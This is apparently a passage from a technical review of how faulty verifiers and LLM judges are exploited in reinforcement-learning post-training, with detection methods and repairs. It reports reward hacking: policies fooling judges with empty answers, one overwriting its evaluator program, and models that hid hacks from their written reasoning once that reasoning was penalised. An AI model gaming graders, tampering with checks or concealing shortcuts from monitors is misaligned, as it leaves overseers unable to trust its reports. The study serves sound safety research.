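Most verifiers make mistakes that depend on some feature of the rollout, such as its format or a particular word, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they kept the exact checker as an oracle, they could follow true accuracy throughout. They trained two models for 500 steps, starting from 20.6% accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B:

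| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

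A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points. One that accepted every answer containing the word "python" lowered it by 85 points, even though its false-positive rate was very low at first because the model rarely used the word.

The two keyword rules differ only in the word they reward, but the policy tends to answer differently when it uses each word. With "Certainly", the policy started with the word and then usually did the sum correctly. Accuracy stalled because every rollout soon earned full reward. With "python", the policy wrote some code and then made up its output, so training reinforced a bad way of doing arithmetic.

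Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that rollouts containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. In the earlier group of eight, the three right answers get +1.29 each and the five wrong ones get −0.77. A phrase that appears in one right and one wrong rollout therefore has a conditional advantage of +0.26, while a phrase that appears in two wrong ones has −0.77.

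They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Frequent phrases with a negative score led to collapse, and frequent phrases with a positive score led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative score mostly faded out. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had nearly the same score (−0.13 and −0.14). The first appeared in 12.8% of the original model's outputs, and final accuracy with it was 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and final accuracy was 89%.

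Several other results show how little the initial error rate reveals:

- A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it trained worse policies.
- A checker that rejected every answer in English began with an FNR close to 1. This only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo found a way to confuse the language detector.
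- When the "python" rule worked only half the time, neither policy exploited it.
- An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect.

The last result means that whether a verifier is safe depends on the policy being trained. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. These are artificial errors on one arithmetic task, although the pattern also held for a 32-billion-parameter model. The same problem arose naturally when Huang and colleagues' policy hacked a fine-tuned verifier with single symbols.

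### Whether accuracy predicts the trained policy

The direct evidence on how accurate a verifier must be appears to conflict. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench*, a test in which a verifier compares each of 2,000 human-labelled answers, half of them correct, with a reference answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with judges of very different accuracy. The two most accurate judges, at 92.0% and 94.8%, produced clear gains, while weaker ones could leave the policy worse than before training. Gupta and Joshi put the boundary between harm and improvement between 81%, where the policy got worse, and 92%.

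Since half the answers in the test are right, a judge with accuracy $a$ has $J = 2a - 1$. The judge at 81.1% has a $J$ of about 0.62, and the worst, at 61.0%, has 0.22. If their errors were random, all of these judges should have improved the policy. The decline suggests that the weaker judges made systematic errors or did worse on the policy's own answers than on the test.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reached a less strict conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics, using 12 models as graders. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) supplied reference verdicts, which the researchers used to measure each grader's agreement on 20 or 40 tasks and to score the trained policies on other tasks.

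These are some of the results on hard medical questions. The values of $J$ are rough estimates based on the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Grader used in training | Agreement with references | $J$ | 8B policy's score | 1.7B policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.79 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
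| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B have almost the same error rates as verifiers, but training with one produced the joint-best 8B policy, while training with the other left the 8B policy performing well below its starting level. Plesner and colleagues don't know why. Qwen3 Next 80B's verdicts matched the references much less often than either model's, but training with it still produced a good 8B policy.

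Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost \$133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and \$0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Across all the 8B comparisons, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of 1.0 point below the best policy. Choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% agreement left an average gap of 2.7 points. On the full medical set, that choice left a gap of 6.2 points and achieved less than half of the available improvement.

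I think "good enough" is fair for these graders, but not for cheap graders in general. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing its results, whereas a trainer would have to choose a grader beforehand. They didn't repeat runs under controlled conditions, so differences of a point or two may be chance. They also trained no policy with a frontier grader, so the comparison doesn't show whether a more expensive grader would have produced a better policy. The final scores also came from language models, and Liu and colleagues' policies had fooled such a judge by refusing to write. In legal and financial training, average response length roughly doubled, to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and it's unclear how much of the added text was useful.

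Both this study and VerifyBench found that very weak judges can do harm, and differences in design explain much of the remaining conflict between them. VerifyBench compared a few judges over a wide range of accuracy, which makes a trend easy to see, while most of Plesner and colleagues' graders fell between 65% and 85%. One wrong verdict reverses the whole reward in VerifyBench, but it usually moves the reward only a little in Plesner and colleagues' study, where rubrics average 11 to 18 criteria and independent mistakes partly cancel. The accuracy figures also aren't directly comparable, because VerifyBench measures agreement with people about final answers, while Plesner and colleagues measure agreement with language models about single criteria.

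This reconciliation doesn't explain the Qwen3 8B grader. Gupta and Joshi also cite an earlier coding study, led by Plesner, in which the policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a verifier, but higher accuracy is only a weak reason to choose one of the remaining verifiers over another.

### Judges that reward empty answers

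Language models used as judges can give credit to answers that contain no solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports finding this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and most were just a generic phrase of the kind used to introduce a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, marked them correct even though it was given the reference answer.

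The researchers then tested many judges on ten such responses, including a blank space, punctuation marks and opening phrases in several languages. The average false-positive rate across the ten on one set of questions from many subjects was 66.2% for Llama-3-70B, 51.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, 10.4% for GPT-4o and below 1% for Claude 4. Specialised verifiers usually did better, but General-Reasoner's accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of problems in one mathematics set. Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reliably helped, but asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote over its verdicts did not.

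To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 verifier training examples, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. They labelled all these sentences wrong because a solution's first sentence typically restates the task without solving any of it. They added them to the original examples and fine-tuned models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both models then rejected nearly all of the ten test responses, although the larger one still accepted some of them about 5% of the time on one dataset. None of the test responses had appeared in the added data. The smaller model still agreed closely with human judgements, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90.

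These tests used fixed answers, with no policy searching for new weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a separate study that did train policies. Ten runs, differing only in random seed, trained on mathematics problems against an unprotected judge, and five collapsed, mostly into producing empty outputs. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe. Fine-tuning the judge on the outputs that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search still found inputs that it accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

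### Comparing a strict version with a lenient one

Software testers look for bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this method to verifiers. A script turns each task into many faulty answers, such as one that contradicts itself or one that mentions the right number in passing. A lenient and a strict version of the verifier then judge every answer. Answers that only the lenient version accepts are worth reading, because each either exposes a loophole or is a valid answer that the strict version is too rigid to recognise.

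Ray built lenient checkers with common bugs, and they accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none, which is less impressive given that Ray wrote the bugs, the fixes and the test cases. Adding the fixes one at a time is more informative. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the accepted wrong answers from 100 of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed them all.

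In a test of existing software, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. In all 10, the right value appeared in the text without a proper final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of these, but it could parse only 76% of answers, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. A third tool, which checks the format of tool calls, accepted none of 80 faulty calls, but only because it failed to parse any of them. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless the trainer also reports how many answers the verifier could parse and how many right ones it accepted.

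The trainer can make the two versions of a learned judge by changing its instructions, for example by telling the strict one to reject any answer it cannot fully confirm.

### A test procedure

1. **Label a sample of the policy's own rollouts.** Rollouts from other models may not contain the habits that this policy will amplify. If few rollouts are right, a random sample will contain too few of them to measure FNR, so it is better to sample accepted and rejected rollouts separately. In the earlier example, the verifier accepts 135 of 1,000 rollouts. Experts could label all 135 and find 40 right, then label a fifth of the 865 rejected ones and find perhaps 2 right, which scales up to 10. That gives an FNR of 10/50, or 20%, and an FPR of 95/950, or 10%. The FNR depends on only two labels here, so a real test should include more of the rejected rollouts.

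2. **Measure both error rates separately for easy and hard problems.** Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which verifiers working without a reference rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest. If such a verifier also accepted 60% of wrong answers to the hard ones, $J$ would be −0.09 there, and training would make the policy worse on the problems where it most needs to improve. The average over all problems could hide this completely. The trainer should also read the false positives and look for a shared word, format or length, then check how often the policy already produces it and whether it usually goes with wrong answers.

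3. **Probe the verifier with trivial answers.** These should include an empty answer, punctuation, a generic opening, a restatement of the question and a bare assertion that the answer is correct, each tried on many different questions. Even if the verifier rejects 300 randomly chosen probes in a row, its true error rate could still be about 1%. Egashira and colleagues' runs each sampled 128,000 rollouts, which gives a policy plenty of chances to find an error that rare.

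4. **Compare a strict and a lenient version on the same rollouts.** An expert should read the disagreements and sort them into loopholes and valid answers. If most are loopholes, the strict version is the better reward. If most are valid answers, the strict version would teach the policy to write in whatever form it happens to accept.

5. **Repeat the tests as the policy changes.** The first round covers only what the original policy writes, and training will change that. A short trial run with several random seeds is a good source of new rollouts, and any that fooled the verifier can go into its training data as wrong answers. The trainer should then repeat the probes with new ones, because a verifier that has learned to reject the old set may still accept others.

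## Detecting exploitation during training and judging the result

A verifier can pass every test before training and still fail once the policy starts finding answers that the verifier overrates. The trainer therefore has to keep checking for this during the run, preferably often enough to stop the run before much damage is done.

### What to log

The most useful record is the proxy reward and an oracle reward, computed at regular intervals on the same fixed sample of prompts. If the sample changed each time, an easier sample could look like progress. The usual sign of exploitation is a proxy reward that keeps rising while the oracle reward stalls or falls. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

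Egashira and colleagues used their exact checker to score all 256 rollouts at every step. When the faulty checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50 of 500, which left the policy little to learn from. Few trainers can afford that many oracle scores, but several cheaper measurements can tell them when to look more closely:

| Measurement | Warning sign |
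|---|---|
| Response length | Steady growth or a sudden drop |
| Empty or nearly empty responses | Any increase |
| Final answers and opening phrases across prompts | The same text for unrelated questions |
| Spread of rewards within each group | Almost every rollout gets full marks |
| Each component of the reward | One component accounts for all of the gain |

These checks have to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi report that the runs that collapsed into empty outputs against an unprotected judge did so within about 170 steps. They also cite a study that planted eight biases in a judge. Policies began exploiting six of them between steps 68 and 478 and never exploited the other two, so finding no exploitation at step 100 is weak evidence that there will be none at step 400.

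Exploitation can also fade and return. In one coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its first attempts to do so failed and it went back to ordinary solutions, but later attempts worked. By the end, the policy hacked in 99.9% of rollouts and solved 1.2% of problems.

A language model oracle can miss exploitation entirely, as the gold judge did when policies learned to refuse ordinary requests. Someone should therefore read a few dozen outputs at each checkpoint, even when the curves look good.

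### A weak grader and a strong one

The most detailed study of exploitation under rubrics is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each field they trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses with the same rubrics but had no part in training.

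Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but did not at the last checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

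Suppose the grader has newly credited three criteria in the toddler's fever rubric: explaining when to seek urgent care (5 points), dosing by weight (3) and plain language (2). All three panel judges reject the credit for dosing because the reply only tells the parent to follow the packaging. Two also reject the credit for plain language, but that doesn't count as an error because the third accepts it. The exploitation rate is 3 of the 10 newly credited points, or 30%. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because an error counts only when the panel is unanimous.

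| Training run | Grader's agreement with the panel (%) | Exploitation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 82.9 | Rose from 39 to 65 |
| Science, weak grader | 75.8 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| Medicine, strong grader | 92.1 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 92.1 | 19–28, no upward trend |

The rise matters more than the level. According to the panel, the untrained policy earned about 25% of the available medical credit. The weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If the policy really met a quarter of the criteria, the grader would credit about 18% correctly and 10% incorrectly, so more than a third of its credits would be wrong before the policy had learned any tricks. The same estimate for the strong grader gives 18%, in the middle of its measured range. Ordinary grading mistakes could therefore explain most of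 the strong grader's rate in medicine, but not the weak grader's climb to 65%. (For the weak grader in science, the estimate is 43%, well below the 63% at the first checkpoint.)

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. The medical runs showed a similar pattern on HealthBench, where the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate under the weak medical grader also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

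The reference panel is made up of models and is only about as accurate as the strong grader. On a separate set of responses labelled by medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong grader scored about 80 and the weak one about 75. The two graders differed by about five points on these fixed responses, but their training results differed greatly. Each configuration ran only once, so the study can't show how much results vary between runs.

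### Three kinds of grading error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described why each one had happened, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds:

| Error | Share (%) | Example with the fever rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0 | The criterion asks for a dose and the interval between doses, and the reply gives only the dose |
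| Treating something implied as if the reply had stated it | 34.6 | The reply mentions high fevers, and the grader assumes it advised calling a doctor |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4 | The criterion asks for dosing by weight, and the reply discusses dosing in general |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. Some of the errors may therefore be easier to fix by changing the rubric than by changing the grader. In 32.9% of all the errors, the criterion had two required parts and the reply met only one. Writing the parts as separate criteria should remove many of these errors, although the researchers didn't try it.

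### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that needs no judge at all, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
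2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each response with the rubric in view, $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$.
3. Compute the same average for the same response with the rubric removed, $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$.
4. Average $\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}$ over all the responses.

The gap is normally negative because the responses are more likely under the instructions that produced them. If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.2, which means the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

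This works because the policy is already good at following a rubric it can see. The untrained medical policy earned 0.75 from the panel when it had the rubric, while no checkpoint trained with the weak grader scored above 0.38 without it. The responses written with the rubric also stayed good throughout training, so they make a stable target.

Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both mostly rise will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. The training reward was always highest at or next to the final checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

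The gap measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is asking for the wrong things.

### When the verdicts are right and the rubric is wrong

The strong grader's medical run looked healthy on all of these measures. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three panel models to compare the trained policy's responses with the original model's. Using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show where the trained policy got worse:

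| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid. Over training, the share of "contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of false claims rose too.

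No person made the comparisons behind the 78.4% figure, and the judges' instructions weren't neutral about length. Conciseness was one of the five qualities to rate, and the judges were to score a long response with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. On HealthBench prompts, where criteria about things to avoid carry 22.5% of the weight, the preference for the untrained model was much weaker. It won 407 (57%) of the 718 comparisons that had a clear winner under both kinds of judging. All three judges found the trained responses less accurate, so the direction of the result is convincing, but its size depends on how one weighs completeness against brevity.

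The rubrics' bias towards content is a specification error, whereas a wrong verdict on a criterion is a verifier error. The two need different tests and different repairs:

| | Verifier error | Specification error |
|---|---|---|
| How to find it | Stronger judges apply the same rubric and disagree | Judges or experts compare responses without the rubric and disagree with its scores |
| What may fix it | A better or retrained judge, or clearer criteria | New criteria or different weights |
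| What won't fix it | Adding criteria that the judge also misreads | A more accurate judge |

The two errors can also add up. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong grader prevented more than half of the decline in both fields, and the remaining decline probably came from the rubrics.

### Repairs and the evidence for them

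**Early stopping** helps most when a run collapses, as in majority-vote training. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak medical grader, it would have helped only a little. Keeping the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81% in panel reward across three policy sizes, and selecting by the self-internalization gap would have reduced that loss to at most 0.13%. On HealthBench, stopping the weak grader's run at its peak would have avoided a 0.015 drop, while switching to the strong grader raised the peak by 0.027. Early stopping also does not fix a specification error that has pushed the policy in the wrong direction since the first step.

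**Using a stronger or retrained verifier** is the best-supported remedy for verifier errors. In addition to Scale AI's comparison, Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning a judge on outputs it had wrongly accepted cut the average number of false positives over ten training runs from 655 to 42. Some weaknesses remained, so a long run may need several rounds of retraining.

**Adding negative criteria** is the obvious fix for rubrics that reward only content, but there is little evidence that it works. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest it but did not test it, and Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfalls from their rubrics made no difference. One problem is that once a reply has failed a criterion, further errors of the same kind don't lower its score. Suppose a rubric gives 1 point for each of ten facts and 2 points for making no false claims. A reply with three of the facts and no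 errors scores 5/12. A reply with seven facts and two errors scores 7/12, and would score the same with a third error. Penalizing every false claim would remove the incentive to risk more errors for more facts, but someone or something would then have to check each claim, as RLAC's validator does.

The wording of the criteria also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing the criteria's meaning cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some criteria did much less harm.

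**Periodic oracle rewards** replace the proxy with the oracle on some training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the oracle on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse with the "python" trigger required it on every second step. With 256 rollouts per step for 500 steps, the first schedule needs 12,800 oracle scores and the second needs 64,000. That many scores is practical when the oracle is a program that does arithmetic, but not when it is a physician. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy kept producing the trigger even with oracle rewards, so the problem could return if those rewards stopped.

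### Penalising what the policy writes in its reasoning

Many policies reason in writing before they answer, and some openly describe the shortcut they are about to take. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally penalised such remarks in a small training run that was not part of any released model, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

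Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), found that terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

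In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although it comes from one small run. A trainer who watched only the reasoning in that other run would have concluded that hacking was declining. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

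A KL penalty, like a penalty on the reasoning, can make a model's reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding a KL penalty led open models to hack while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly.

Reading the policy's reasoning is still useful as long as the reasoning doesn't affect the reward, but the trainer also has to examine what the policy did. Language models can help with this. Gupta and Joshi cite a detector whose macro-F1 on synthetic coding hacks rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it compared ten attempts at once instead of judging each alone, though it remained poor at recognising hacks that depend on what the code means. In another study, an auditing agent with no information about the training judge flagged all six runs where hacking had occurred.

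### Judging a claimed gain

An improvement on a benchmark doesn't show that the reward carried useful information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the true answers. A new learned reward that gained 22 points on the same model and test would have done only about as well as random rewards.

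This is surprising because a random reward is equally likely to be given to right and wrong rollouts. Its Youden's index is zero, so the policy should drift without improving. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

The first explanation is clipping. GRPO usually limits how much an update can change a token's probability, for example to a factor of 1.2. A token with probability 0.02 hits that limit at 0.024, but a token at 0.9 never does, because its probability can't exceed 1. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics.

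The second explanation is contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the endings of more than half of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%, so reinforcement learning may just bring out answers that were already in the model's training data. In the study that proposed this explanation, only correct rewards produced stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark.

A third group of researchers argues that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn from. They think the gains depend on how strong the model is at the start, and they report gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family.

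Contamination fits the original results best. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. But contamination can't easily explain gains on other model families, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A cleaner test would be to train several families with random rewards, with and without clipping, and score them only on problems written after their training data ended.

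Whichever explanation is right, a claimed gain is more believable if it is larger than the gain from a random-reward baseline, appears in several model families and holds on new problems. Much of the published evidence does not show gains in several model families. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

The test also has to be large enough. Verma reports that the ranking of candidates changed when an evaluation grew from 36 examples to 500. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 points with 36 examples and 2 points with 500, so the smaller test can't separate policies that differ by 5 points.

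Averages can hide losses on individual problems, as they did in the study where voting lost far more problems than it gained. An easy check is to sample each problem several times before and after training and count how many improved and how many got worse. Training can also damage abilities that the benchmark doesn't cover. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where noisy rewards lowered a Llama model's score on ARC-C, a science test, from 73.9 to 43.9.

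Finally, the evaluator should use different criteria from the training judge, as well as come from a different developer. Scale AI's panel had models from three companies, but it still judged that the policy had improved when it used the rubric. The decline showed only when the same models judged without the rubric. For work such as medical advice, the best final check is a blind comparison by experts who haven't seen the rubric.

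Readers can apply these tests only if a study reports enough detail. Gupta and Joshi recommend that every study report:

- the verifier's exact version and settings, and separately those of the final evaluator, since the way a program extracts answers can alone shift scores on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points;
- the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training;
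- an oracle reward beside the training reward;
- results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one;
- the chance of solving a problem in several attempts as well as in one;
- results from several random seeds, or some other measure of variation;
- for rewards without labels, how often the rewards themselves were right, in addition to how often the majority answer was.
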